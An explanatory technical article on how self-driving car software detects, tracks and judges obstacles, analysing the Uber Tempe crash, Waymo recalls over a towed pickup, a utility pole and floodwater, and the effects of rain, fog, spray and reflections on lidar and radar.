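A car that brakes at a constant rate a over a distance d slows from v₀ to

v = √(v₀² − 2ad)

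With 22 m left, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s. If it had braked immediately at 7 m/s², it would have hit the woman at 8 m/s, or about 18 mph. Under Uber's jerk limit, the car would have covered the 22 m before its braking built up to 7 m/s². It would have slowed by only 3.7 m/s and hit her at about 35 mph.

| Braking | Result |
|---|---|
| What happened | Impact at about 39 mph |
| From 1.2 s, up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | Impact at about 35 mph |
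| From 1.2 s, up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ | Impact at about 24 mph |
| From 1.2 s, 7 m/s² immediately | Impact at about 18 mph |
| From 1.2 s, 9 m/s² immediately | Stops about 1 m short |
| From 2.6 s, up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | Stops about 8 m short |

The car was already slowing slightly for a planned turn. These calculations leave that out, and including it would lower the 35 mph figure by a few miles per hour. The 9 m/s² row uses the deceleration that police found the Volvo could reach on that road. Real brakes take time to reach full force, so the car would probably still have hit her, but at a much lower speed. The lower speed matters because a car at 18 mph has about a fifth of the energy of one at 39 mph.

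Action suppression was a bad rule, but removing it would not have helped much while the jerk limit stayed at 5 m/s³. The late prediction contributed far more to the crash. Even with both of Uber's braking limits in force, the car could have stopped in time if it had started braking about 2.2 s before impact, which was 3.4 s after the radar first detected the pedestrian.

Braking late can also prevent a crash by giving the person time to get out of the way. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² from 1.2 s before impact, it would have reached the woman about 0.4 s later, long enough for her to walk another half a metre. Volvo simulated its own emergency braking with 20 variations in her speed and direction. The brakes came on 1.4 s before impact, and in 17 of the 20 the car missed her because she had time to walk clear. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo was assessing its own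 product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a track with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and started again in December 2018. By then its software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. Uber had shortened action suppression in stages, checking the effect of each, and then removed it. The car would now brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber also raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

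When Uber ran the new software on the sensor data from the crash, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m and began braking more than 4 s before the original impact. Uber did this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied closely.

Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed action suppression. If that is right, the delay was unnecessary under the new test conditions, but those conditions were much easier than the ones in Tempe. The cars drove a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, software that recognises a pedestrian at 88 m has about 7 s before full braking must begin, compared with about 3 s at 45 mph. A one-mile loop also contains few of the shadows, signs and other harmless things that can set off a false alarm.

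Uber made several changes at once, so its report cannot show what each of them did. Removing a delay normally reduces misses but increases false alarms. Keeping the tracking history can reduce both kinds of error, because it gives the software better evidence without adding a delay. The improved tracking may have offset any false alarms caused by removing the delay.

### The towed pickup in Phoenix

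On 11 December 2023, a Waymo robotaxi in Phoenix detected a pickup truck but predicted its movement wrongly and hit it. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards along a centre turn lane. The pickup's trailing wheels were turned, so it travelled at an angle and stuck out into the lane to the right, where the Waymo car was approaching from behind. The car's front left corner touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

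Both impacts were at low relative speed, nobody was hurt, and neither car had passengers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the filing for recall 24E-013, covers 444 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software nine days after the collisions and had updated every car before it filed the recall in February 2024.

In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), Waymo blamed a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. A vehicle usually moves in line with its body, and a trailer usually follows whatever is pulling it. Both patterns help predict where a vehicle will go, but this pickup followed neither. Waymo did not publish the path its software predicted, but the software may have expected the pickup to swing back behind the tow truck and leave the lane clear.

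In Tempe the category kept changing, but Waymo reported no such problem with the pickup. Even a correct and stable category can mislead the software if the object doesn't move the way others in that category normally do. Assuming that the pickup would keep moving as it had for the past few seconds might have worked better.

Waymo called the situation "exceptionally rare", and its cars had by then driven more than 10 million miles without a driver. But every car in the fleet runs the same software, so two cars that meet the same odd object are likely to make the same mistake.

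### How newer systems handle changing categories

Newer trackers are designed to keep following an object while its classification is uncertain. The *multi_object_tracker* documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, describes a tracker that runs a pedestrian model and a bicycle model on the same object at the same time. If the label changes from one to the other, the tracker already has an up-to-date estimate of the object's position and speed.

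This protection has limits. By default, Autoware can match a new detection to an existing track only if both belong to the same group. Cars, trucks, buses and trailers form one group, pedestrians, bicycles and motorcycles another, and unknown objects a third. The labels in Tempe moved between all three groups, so the tracker would probably have had to start again each time the group changed. Autoware also estimates the speed of unknown objects but doesn't pass it on by default, which is similar to Uber's treatment of "other" objects as stationary. Developers can change both settings.

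Autoware has other ways to avoid losing an object. Its *Perception component reference implementation design*, for version 2.0.0, allows up to 12 detectors to feed one tracker, with a setting for whether to trust each detector's labels. If one detector misses an object, the tracker can continue with the others. The planner also receives the lidar points from obstacles, whatever category the software has given them.

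Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, tracks moving objects even if it can't identify them. The company has described predicting an object's path "without knowing what it is" (Aurora, 2021). *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (Aurora, 2026) explains that the current tracker goes back to the raw lidar, radar and camera data for each object, and uses the history of that data to keep correcting its estimates of the object's position, speed and orientation. Mislabeling an object does less damage if the tracker still has the sensor measurements.

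Aurora's lidar also measures speed directly, using the Doppler effect, so a new track can start with some information about speed. Like radar, though, it measures only speed toward or away from the sensor, so it would have picked up little of the woman's movement across the road in Tempe. For a person 107 m ahead and 8 m to the side, walking straight across at 1.4 m/s, it would measure only about 0.1 m/s. The tracker still needs several positions to calculate the rest.

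Waymo gives its prediction software a list of objects and "embeddings", sets of numbers in which a neural network summarises what the sensors measured. These can carry details that a label leaves out, such as the odd angle of a towed pickup. Separate software checks each planned path before the car follows it. Waymo also uses a vision-language model, which applies general knowledge to images, to interpret unusual scenes. But Waymo (2026) acknowledges that such models are too slow for real-time control, so a faster system that combines the sensor data has to handle emergencies. Neither Aurora nor Waymo reports in these accounts how often its software loses track of an object.

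Many trackers use a Kalman filter, which predicts where an object will be next, compares this with the new measurement and takes a value between the two, closer to the less uncertain one. Most use the same uncertainty settings for every category of object, though a pedestrian can change direction much faster than a truck. In *CANMOT*, Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026) gave each category its own settings and tested the method on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. The method substantially reduced identity switches, in which the tracker gives an object a new identity and so loses its history. They also found that standard trackers severely underestimated their own errors. A planner that relies on those estimates may leave too little room around an object. Settings chosen by category could make tracking worse, though, when the category is wrong.

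Tracking is much less reliable for categories the tracker did not learn in training. *NOVA* (2026) tested a new method on such objects using a score that starts at 100 and falls with every miss, false alarm and identity switch. On nuScenes, the new method scored 19.6, up from 2.7 for an earlier one. On another collection of drives, a related score was below −100 with either of two detectors, mainly because the detectors made so many errors. A tracker can keep following an object whose label is uncertain, but it still depends on a detector to find the object.

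## How does a car judge what it can safely drive over or through?

When a car detects an object in its path, it still has to decide whether the object is safe to hit. A paper bag, a heap of leaves and a lump of concrete can all show up in lidar data as a shin-high cluster of points in the middle of the lane. The car should stop for the concrete, but stopping on a highway for the bag could cause a crash.

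Obstacles that are safe to hit differ from dangerous ones mainly in weight and stiffness. Suppose a car at 65 mph hits a cardboard box weighing half a kilogram. The box crumples and takes a twentieth of a second to reach the car's speed, so the average force on the car is about 290 newtons, roughly the weight of 30 kg. A 15 kg concrete block doesn't crumple. If it reaches the car's speed in a hundredth of a second, the average force is about 44,000 newtons, 150 times as much. The car's sensors don't measure weight or stiffness, so its software has to infer them.

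### Sorting the harmless from the hard

In the Waymo patent application *Determining Drivability of Objects for Autonomous Vehicles*, Ferguson, Wendel and colleagues (2018) wrote that self-driving cars often stop abruptly or swerve for objects they could drive over. They proposed using a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to sort objects into "drivable" and "not drivable".

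The software first excludes vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians from this assessment, because the car must avoid them anyway. It can also exclude anything outside the car's lane, anything already in the stored map, and anything close to bumper height, which no driver would want to drive over. The classifier then uses the size, shape, texture, reflectivity and movement of each remaining object to calculate how likely it is that the car can safely drive over it. If that likelihood passes a threshold, the car keeps to its path, perhaps slowing gradually first. Otherwise it stops or steers around the object. The application also describes straddling a low piece of scrap metal so that it passes between the wheels, and slowing down for a squirrel, which will probably run off.

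The labels can come from traffic. If the Waymo car, or another car it can see, drives over an object, the software can label that object drivable without anyone having to inspect it. But some dangerous objects will be labelled drivable this way, because drivers sometimes hit things they noticed too late, and a tyre may go flat a mile later, out of sight of the car following.

The application calls an object "drivable" if the car can pass over it without damage to itself, even if the object is damaged. Mission Local's *Waymo rolls toward San Francisco airport showdown brewing* (2024) describes a Waymo car that nearly rolled over a hose that firefighters were using on a fire in February 2023. A hose would probably do a car little harm. The article also mentions a Waymo car that drove into wet cement.

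Whether a car can drive over something also depends on the car and its speed. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) tested an off-road vehicle whose software classed a ditch as jumpable at high speed and a metal fence as impassable at any speed. When the researchers changed the settings to simulate a slow vehicle, the software steered around the ditch as well. On an ordinary road, obstacles are usually more dangerous to drive over at higher speeds. A car can creep over a plank that would burst a tyre at 65 mph, so a fixed label of "drivable" isn't enough.

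### The cues and how they fail

A car's camera can often recognize an object, such as a shopping bag or a brick, but knowing what type of object it is isn't always enough to judge whether the car can drive over it. *STONE Dataset* (2026), a collection of off-road recordings, includes a scene where low ground plants and a roadside bush are both categorized as "vegetation", but a robot can cross only the plants.

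The same work tested how well existing models could mark out passable ground. The score was the area marked passable in both the model's output and the correct answer, divided by the area marked passable in either. One model scored 14.5% with cameras and 21.1% with lidar. It did better on impassable areas, scoring 33.7% with cameras and 55.2% with lidar. The gap between cameras and lidar suggests that measuring shape accurately helps a good deal. A robotaxi should do better because roads are much tidier than open country.

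A car can pass over anything lower than its underside if the wheels miss it, so it helps to measure an object's height. *Lost and Found* (2016), a study of small road hazards, labelled a flat piece of wood as non-hazardous but a wooden pallet as an obstacle. But height is hard to measure from far away. If a lidar's rows of laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart, they are 26 cm apart at 75 m, and the spacing doesn't shrink to 5 cm until the car is 14 m away, a distance it covers in half a second at 65 mph. Cameras and repeated scans give more detail, but the software may still have to decide what to do before it can distinguish an object 5 cm tall from one 15 cm tall.

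A car also can't tell from an obstacle's height how hard it is. In *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025), researchers filled a narrow passage with two kinds of equally tall obstacle, one safe to drive over and one risky. A model that used only height kept the vehicle at a constant speed until it hit an obstacle very hard. A model that used the full shape and the direction of approach slowed the vehicle in advance and put the least force on the tyres. The researchers point out that a vehicle with the height-only model would have to drive everywhere at a speed safe for the worst obstacle it might meet.

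Laser pulses can give some idea of whether an object is solid. Part of a pulse may pass between the leaves of a bush and bounce off something behind it, so the bush appears as scattered points at several depths, whereas a wall appears as a clean surface. But a dense heap of wet leaves also appears as a clean surface, and a wire fence would damage the car even though it lets most of the pulses through.

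Radar responds strongly to metal, so a harmless crushed drinks can may return a stronger echo than a dangerous wooden beam. Radio waves pass through thin plastic, which is why carmakers can mount radars behind bumpers. A radar might therefore detect a steel tool inside a plastic bag, but a brick in the same bag would return a much weaker echo.

Other drivers' reactions may be the best evidence. If three cars in a row drive over a bag without slowing, it is probably harmless, and if all three swerve, the self-driving car should slow down before its sensors can make out the reason. But a truck can clear an object that would hit the underside of a car, and on an empty road there are no other drivers to observe.

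Since every cue can fail, the designer has to choose how much risk to accept. *TravSUITE* (2026) tested software on an off-road vehicle along a 1.4 km course where it had to drive through tall vegetation but avoid unfamiliar obstacles. When the researchers set the software to accept less risk, the vehicle avoided more objects and drove more slowly, but people had to intervene less often.

### A brick in the bag

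Cues that accurately show the surface can still mislead a car about what is underneath. A bag with a brick in it looks like any other bag. Leaves that fill a pothole level with the road look flatter, and so safer, than a loose heap on undamaged asphalt.

Whether a bag moves in the wind can help a car judge its weight. A breeze of 5 m/s (11 mph) pushes on a bag 30 cm across with a force of about 1.5 newtons, many times the weight of an empty plastic bag. Friction holds a 2.5 kg brick in place with about 12 newtons, so a bag with a brick in it would slide only in a wind of more than 30 mph. A bag that slides along the road in a breeze is therefore almost certainly light. A bag that stays still might hold a brick, but it might also be empty and wet, or sheltered from the wind.

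Even with more training data, a classifier can't always distinguish a harmless bag from a dangerous one. Suppose one bag in 1,000 contains something hard but looks exactly like the others. The best a classifier can do is give each bag a 99.9% chance of being harmless. The car then needs a response that works tolerably well whether or not the bag contains something hard.

### Driving over, braking or swerving

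The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a US research organisation, estimated that road debris contributed to about 50,700 police-reported crashes a year from 2011 to 2014, with 9,800 injuries and 125 deaths a year. About 46 of those deaths, or nearly 37%, followed a swerve to avoid an object. Automotive Fleet's *American drivers fail to secure their loads* adds that drivers who overcorrect at the last moment can lose control.

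These figures don't give the risk of a single swerve, because nobody counts the swerves that prevent a crash. They also describe human drivers, who may be startled, whereas a computer can limit its steering to what the tyres' grip allows. But a computer that swerves for an empty bag still adds risk for no benefit.

At highway speed, a car needs less room to swerve than to stop. Moving 2 m sideways with a sideways acceleration of at most 3 m/s² takes 1.6 s. At 65 mph, including a half-second delay, swerving takes 62 m and stopping on a dry road takes 75 m. On the wet road from the earlier table, where the tyres can manage only 2.4 m/s², swerving takes 68 m and stopping takes 190 m. But the wet-road swerve would use all the tyres' grip, so any misjudgement would start a skid. The car also has to be sure that nobody is beside it.

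The table compares the choices for a bag that the car detects 100 m ahead at 65 mph on a dry road.

| Response | If the bag is empty | If it holds a brick |
|---|---|---|
| Drive over it at 65 mph | Almost no harm | Possible damage to a tyre or the underside, or loss of control |
| Slow gently to 50 mph, then drive over it | Gap behind shrinks by about 10 m | Impact with 41% less energy |
| Brake hard to a stop | Gap behind shrinks by about 44 m | Car stops in time |
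| Swerve 2 m | Risk of a skid or a sideswipe | Car misses it |

As before, the gaps are based on a reaction time of 1.5 s for the driver behind. A driver following one second behind would hit the car if it braked to a stop, but not if it slowed gently.

To weigh these outcomes using invented figures, suppose a needless hard stop does 1 unit of harm on average and hitting a brick at 65 mph does 50. If one bag in 1,000 holds a brick, driving over the bag at 65 mph does 0.05 units of harm on average, and braking hard does almost 1. Slowing gently to 50 mph and then driving over it does about 0.04, if the slowing itself does 0.01 and the harm from a brick is proportional to the impact energy. Hard braking does less harm than driving over the bag at full speed only when the chance of a brick is above about 2%. For something that looks like a light bag, then, the car should usually slow a little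 and drive over it, straddling it if possible.

### The utility pole in Phoenix

Wessling (2024) reports in *Waymo updates software after robotaxi drives into telephone pole* that an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley on 21 May 2024. The car was on its way to pick up a passenger and hit the pole at 8 mph as it pulled over. Poles lined both sides of the alley, level with the road and with no kerb in front of them, and yellow stripes marked the path for vehicles. Nobody was hurt, but the car had some damage.

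The car had ample room to stop. At 8 mph it needed less than 3 m, even with half a second's delay. Nor had perception failed to detect the pole. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a collision could happen when four conditions held together:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between the pole and the surface the car could drive on.
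- The perception system gave the pole a "low damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car react and steer clear.

A damage score is a value that the car's perception system assigns to an object, and it affects whether the car avoids that object. Waymo has not published how it calculates the score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do. A paper bag should get a low score so that the car can drive over it without braking. But if a dangerous object wrongly gets a low score, the car may hit it even after detecting it correctly.

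Waymo's filing lists the cause as "not reported", so it isn't clear why a solid wooden pole scored low. The classifier in the earlier patent application would not have assessed the pole at all, because it was too tall. The software in 2024 evidently could give tall objects a low score. A plausible reason is that hanging branches and long grass can also be tall, and a car that never touched them would get stuck in many alleys. A bare pole is similar in shape to a slender young tree.

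The other conditions meant that the car lacked protections that would normally have made up for the bad score. A mapped edge would have kept the car away from the pole, and so would a nearby bin that the car would steer around. But these protections were not independent, because an alley with no kerb is a likely place for a map to lack a hard edge, and it may also have few objects besides the poles.

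Waymo corrected the score's effect with new software that responds better to poles and similar permanent objects, and installed it in every car between 29 May and 3 June. It also added hard road edges to the map between such objects and the drivable surface, and all the cars were using the new map by 6 June. The planner should not cross a hard edge, so the edge protects the car even if perception gives a pole a low score again. This works only where Waymo has mapped the pole correctly. Elsewhere, the car has to rely on the software.

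Waymo's Safety Board decided on 5 June that the problem called for a recall. The company filed the recall on 10 June, covering all 672 cars that could drive without a human. Wessling notes that Waymo updated the software at its depot rather than over the air.

### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit, detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and still drove on at reduced speed, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car into Salado Creek in San Antonio, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had become stranded in floodwater in the city earlier that month.

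The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with Waymo's fifth- and sixth-generation systems. On faster roads, these vehicles "may slow but not stop" for water they may not be able to get through. In the filing, Waymo gives no cause for this defect. Slowing down is a good compromise for a bag or a puddle, because an impact does much less harm at lower speed. Slowing helps much less in a flood, where even a slow car can float.

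Water a few tens of centimetres deep can carry a car away. If the underside of a car were a flat, watertight box 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, every 10 cm of water above the bottom of the box would support about 800 kg, so a two-tonne car would start to float with about 25 cm of water above its underside. Real cars leak, but moving water can push a car sideways before it floats, because the tyres lose grip as the water supports more of the car's weight.

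The depth of water on a road depends on the road below, but a car's sensors measure at most the water's surface. Calm water 30 m from a roof-mounted sensor 1.9 m up reflects about two-thirds of the light that reaches it at that angle, so a camera records mostly sky and buildings, and most of a laser pulse bounces away from the car. Muddy water also blocks the light that gets through the surface. According to CSBN News (2026), Glen Chou of Georgia Tech told a local broadcaster that lidar pulses reflect unpredictably off water and that heavy rain makes it harder to judge depth from camera images. The site adds that radar is no better.

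A car could in principle work out the depth of floodwater from a map that includes the height of the road. Still water is level, so the height of the road at the water's edge gives the height of the surface everywhere. If the road drops 4 cm for every metre, the water is 60 cm deep 15 m from the edge. But the map shows the road as it was before the storm, and fast-flowing water is not level. A report from the news agency UPI in the Miami Herald (2026) warns that water that looks shallow can hide washed-out pavement or stalled vehicles.

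Other traffic can also help a car judge where it can drive through water. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that a 20-minute ride on 20 May took Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, two and a half hours because her Waymo car got stuck three times. Under a bridge, cars were getting through easily in the left lane, which suggested that it was the better choice, but her car took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and got stuck.

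### The unfinished remedy

On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive to keep them away from floods, using weather information and changes to its maps. This avoids having to judge depth, but only if Waymo knows that a flood is coming. In Atlanta a month later, more than 2 inches of rain fell during rush hour. CSBN News reports that water was standing in the streets before the National Weather Service issued any flood warning. Waymo told AJC that its flood measures were in place but that the storm had been rapid and unpredicted.

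By 21 May Waymo had halted its service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo later resumed service in Houston and opened it to everyone in August.

Waymo called the restrictions an interim remedy and said it was developing a final one. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), told the company to file an amended report describing the final remedy. Waymo does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), for a later recall over freeway construction zones, did describe a finished software remedy.

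The problem returned in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents based on press reports. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled elsewhere in the city, and Waymo paused the service at about 11 a.m. ABC News reported in *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) that Waymo paused the service again from 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, this time before the storm arrived, because more storms and very high tides were forecast for that week.

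## How do weather, glare and reflections create false obstacles and hide real ones?

Rain, snow and fog interfere with a car's sensors. A lidar can record a snowflake as a solid point, and fog can hide a parked car. Glass, wet asphalt and low sun cause similar errors in clear weather. The spray behind a truck can cause both a false alarm and a miss, by looking like an obstacle while it hides the truck.

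### Rain, snow, spray and exhaust

A lidar records a point wherever enough laser light comes back, and a snowflake near the sensor can reflect enough to create a false point. The beam spreads as it travels, so a flake 5 mm across covers about a tenth of the beam at 3 m, where the beam is 1.5 cm wide, but only 0.3% at 50 m, where it is 9 cm wide. Yan and Bengtsson (2026), in *IDSOR*, simulated rain and snow of different intensities and fitted a curve to the distances of the false points. On that curve, the average false point is about 5 m from the sensor, and roughly nine in ten are within 10 m.

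Snowflakes and raindrops move, so the lidar points they produce change from one scan to the next, and software that waits for the next scan can discard many of them. Spray lasts longer because a vehicle on a wet road drags a plume behind it, so the lidar of a following car detects something in roughly the same place in every scan. *SemanticSpray++* (2024) describes recordings in which a test car followed a small car or a large van along a wet airstrip at 50 to 130 km/h, 20 to 30 m behind. People labelled the lidar points from these drives for *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) and found nearly half as many points on spray as on vehicles.

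*A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles* (2021) describes how object detectors performed when a vehicle overtook the test car and threw up spray. The lidar detector reported nonexistent objects inside the plume and failed to detect the vehicle producing it. Spray and water on the windscreen also lowered the contrast of the camera images. The camera detector reported small false objects around the rear lights and missed some vehicles completely, mostly at night.

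Exhaust has a similar effect in cold weather, when the warm gas condenses into a cloud. *Detection of Condensed Vehicle Gas Exhaust in LiDAR Point Clouds* (2022) cites an experiment in which a lidar recorded more points from the exhaust and fewer from the car as the air got colder. A car that pulls away from a standstill can leave several clouds in the path of the next car in the queue.

### Fog

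A fog droplet is only about a hundredth of a millimetre across, too small for a lidar to record by itself. But there are so many droplets that together they scatter much of the light out of the beam. The share of light that gets through a distance R of fog is e^(−kR), where k describes how thick the fog is. Visibility, V, is roughly the distance at which the contrast of a dark object drops to 5%, which makes k equal to 3/V. A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, and its echo also spreads out on the way back, so the power that reaches the lidar is proportional to

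e^(−2kR) / R²

The table applies this to a lidar that can detect a certain object at 100 m in clear air. The last column gives the highest speed from which a car could stop within the lidar's range, assuming a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s² on a damp road.

| Visibility | Light left after 50 m out and back | Lidar range | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | Nearly all | 100 m | 65 mph |
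| 200 m | 22% | 48 m | 44 mph |
| 100 m | 5% | 35 m | 37 mph |
| 50 m | 0.25% | 24 m | 29 mph |

A more powerful lidar increases detection range only modestly in fog. One that could detect an object at 200 m in clear air would detect it at 48 m in fog with 100 m visibility, compared with 35 m for the less powerful lidar.

Fog also sends some light straight back, and this echo can be stronger than the echo from an object behind the fog. Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues (2026), in *Fog-FWL*, measured how often that happens. They parked up to three vehicles 10 to 20 m from a lidar, used a machine to blow fog in front of them, and recorded 7,527 scans. Most lidars report only the two or three strongest echoes of each pulse. In the hardest recordings, where the fog cut the vehicles' echoes to less than 40% of their normal strength, the object's echo was among the strongest three for only 34.9% of pulses.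 Even in the mildest recordings, a lidar that kept two echoes would have lost the object on about a fifth of pulses. Patches of machine-made fog can be much denser than the fog on most roads, so these rates describe a severe case.

The researchers want lidars to keep the whole received signal so that software can search it for weak echoes. Their sensor divides the signal from each of its 204,800 directions into 700 time slots, producing 143 million numbers per scan. That is more than 200 times as many as it would produce if it kept only three echoes per pulse. Commercial lidars discard this data inside the sensor.

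Fog hardly affects a car's radar, because its waves are about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet. But radar gives a much coarser picture of what it detects.

### Filtering out the weather

Developers use several kinds of filter to delete points caused by weather before the software looks for objects. Density filters delete isolated points, because a solid surface usually produces many points close together and falling snow doesn't. These filters have to allow for distance, since the points on a solid surface are also more spread out when it is farther from the car. Intensity filters delete faint points, because a snowflake returns little light.

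Other filters use multiple echoes. Part of a pulse may hit a snowflake while the rest carries on to a car behind it, so the software can drop the earlier echo and keep the later one. This removes a real obstacle if the earlier echo came from a wire or a thin branch. Developers can also train a neural network to recognise points caused by weather, but they have to label huge numbers of points or find a way to generate the labels automatically.

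Yan and Bengtsson's own filter combines density and intensity. For each point it calculates the average distance to the nearest neighbouring points, and deletes the point if that distance is at least

T = s·T₀·(1 − w·h)

Here T₀ is a threshold calculated from the whole scan, and s sets how readily the filter removes points. The value h is near 1 for a faint point and 0 for the brightest, and w is largest at the distances where weather points are most common. The filter therefore keeps a faint point near the car only if it has close neighbours. Brightness matters less farther away, because real objects look faint there too.

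Yan and Bengtsson tested this filter and three older ones on part of the Winter Adverse Driving Dataset, a collection of lidar scans in which people have labelled the falling snow. That part has 170,882 labelled points.

| Filter | Snow points deleted | Share of deleted points that were real |
|---|---|---|
| DROR (density) | 87% | 13% |
| DSOR (density) | 93% | 17% |
| DDIOR (density and intensity) | 97% | 53% |
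| IDSOR (their own) | 93% | 9% |

DDIOR deleted more snow than the other filters, but it also deleted by far the most of the real scene, which made up more than half of what it removed. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers tuned the other filters to the data but used DDIOR with its recommended settings.

Researchers added simulated rain of 50 mm an hour, a torrential downpour, to a lidar scan of a railway crossing in Sweden. They then tested two filters, DSOR and DROR, which remove rain by deleting sparse points. Both kept the car and the three pedestrians in the scene, but DSOR deleted the signal towers beside the track entirely, and DROR deleted parts of them. The towers are solid enough to wreck a car, but they are thin, so they produce few points.

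A small object on the road is even easier to lose. A lidar with beams 0.2 degrees apart gets about four points from a piece of black tyre 30 cm across and 40 m ahead, and they are faint because black rubber reflects little light. A filter that removes faint points with few neighbours may well delete all four. The average share of points lost doesn't reveal this problem, because a large object such as a wall is still easy to recognise after losing a sixth of its points.

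Park and Shim (2026), in *LIORNet*, argue that deleting snow matters more than keeping every real point. One version of their neural network deleted 95.8% of the snow in the winter dataset and 15.7% of the real points. They point out that the main structures in the scene survived, which is a reasonable defence if a car only needs to find walls and other vehicles, but it also has to avoid debris, and for that the defence is weak.

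The researchers also tested a version of the filter that left points beyond 20 m alone, since few snowflakes return an echo from that far away. The share of deleted points that were not snow fell from 53% to 33%, while the share of snow deleted fell only from 96% to 92%. This version avoids deleting small objects at the distances where a fast car has to detect them. But the filter still operates within 20 m, and a car travelling at 25 mph can stop within 15 m, so a slow car still relies on filtered data for its last decisions about stopping.

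Processing speed also matters. In Park and Shim's comparison, DROR took 3.5 seconds to process one scan, while their own network took 23 milliseconds. A car at 65 mph travels 102 m in 3.5 seconds.

Newer filters can do better on selected data. *Adaptive Dual-Weighted Gravitational Point Cloud Denoising Method* (2025) reports that its filter deleted 98% of the noise in a snowy scan from Canada, and that only 1% of the deleted points were real, or about 15 points in a scan of 43,502. But this was a single scan, and the piece of tyre returned fewer than 15 points, so losing that many could still hide a small obstacle.

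### Ghosts in radar data

Radio waves bounce off guardrails, walls, other vehicles and the road itself. A radar calculates distance as if the wave travelled in a straight line both ways. If the wave bounced off another surface on the way, the radar reports an object in the wrong place. Engineers call this false object a ghost.

Suppose a car is 40 m ahead of the radar and a long wall runs parallel to the road, 10 m to the side. The path to the car via the wall is 44.7 m long. A wave that goes out via the wall and comes straight back travels 84.7 m, so the radar places a ghost object straight ahead at 42.4 m, just beyond the real car. A wave that bounces off the wall both ways produces a ghost at 44.7 m, on the far side of the wall. Waves can also bounce back and forth between the two cars. After two round trips, the radar reports an object at 80 m that is closing twice as fast as the real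 one.

A false object, or ghost, directly behind a real car usually does little harm, because the real car is closer and the software must respond to it first. Ghosts beyond a guardrail are more of a problem on a bend, where the space behind the rail lies straight ahead. Ghosts can also corrupt measurements of real objects. *DoGFlow* (2025) explains that when direct and indirect echoes overlap, points on the same object can appear to move at contradictory speeds. A tracker that relies on those speeds may then predict the wrong path for the object.

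Radar can detect a "ghost", an obstacle that isn't there, when its wave bounces off a wall on the way to or from a real object. One way to expose a ghost is to compare the direction in which the wave left the radar with the direction from which it returned. These match for a direct echo but differ if the wave bounced off the wall in only one direction of travel. In *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, Kweon and Monga (2026) improved such a method to work better with weak signals, though they tested it only in numerical experiments. This comparison alone would not expose a ghost if the wave bounced off the wall both ways, because the wave would leave and return in the same direction. Software can sometimes rule out that ghost because it lies behind a wall that lidar or a map has already located.

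Deleting every suspected ghost can make real objects harder to detect, as can deleting suspected snow. *Ghost Points Matter* (2025), a study of roadside radar in tunnels, found that discarding the ghosts left too few points to detect vehicles accurately. The researchers instead worked out where each wave had bounced and moved the ghost points back to the vehicles they came from. This is much easier than it would be from a moving car, because the radar and the tunnel walls both stay in place.

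### Glass, mirrors and wet roads

Glass can reflect laser pulses, just as a wall can reflect radio waves. If a pulse hits a shop window, bounces off to a pedestrian on the pavement and returns the same way, the lidar records a pedestrian inside the shop. A camera records the reflection as well, so both sensors can show the same false object. A car driving at 25 mph towards a mirrored wall would detect its own reflection as a car coming the other way at 25 mph.

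Reflective surfaces can also be hard to detect. A mirror or a polished metal tanker reflects most of a lidar pulse away from the sensor unless the pulse hits it squarely, so the lidar may record only a few points from a very large object. In a camera image, the side of the tanker may show mostly reflections of the road and sky.

Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) note in *Ghost-FWL* that these ghosts have become more common as lidars have improved, because a more sensitive lidar also picks up weaker indirect echoes. They recorded 24,412 labelled scans around glass walls and shop fronts and trained a neural network to tell ghosts from real objects by the shape of the received signal. Removing the ghosts cut the number of false detections they caused to about a fiftieth. Like the fog study, which has several of the same authors, this work needs the full signal that commercial lidars discard.

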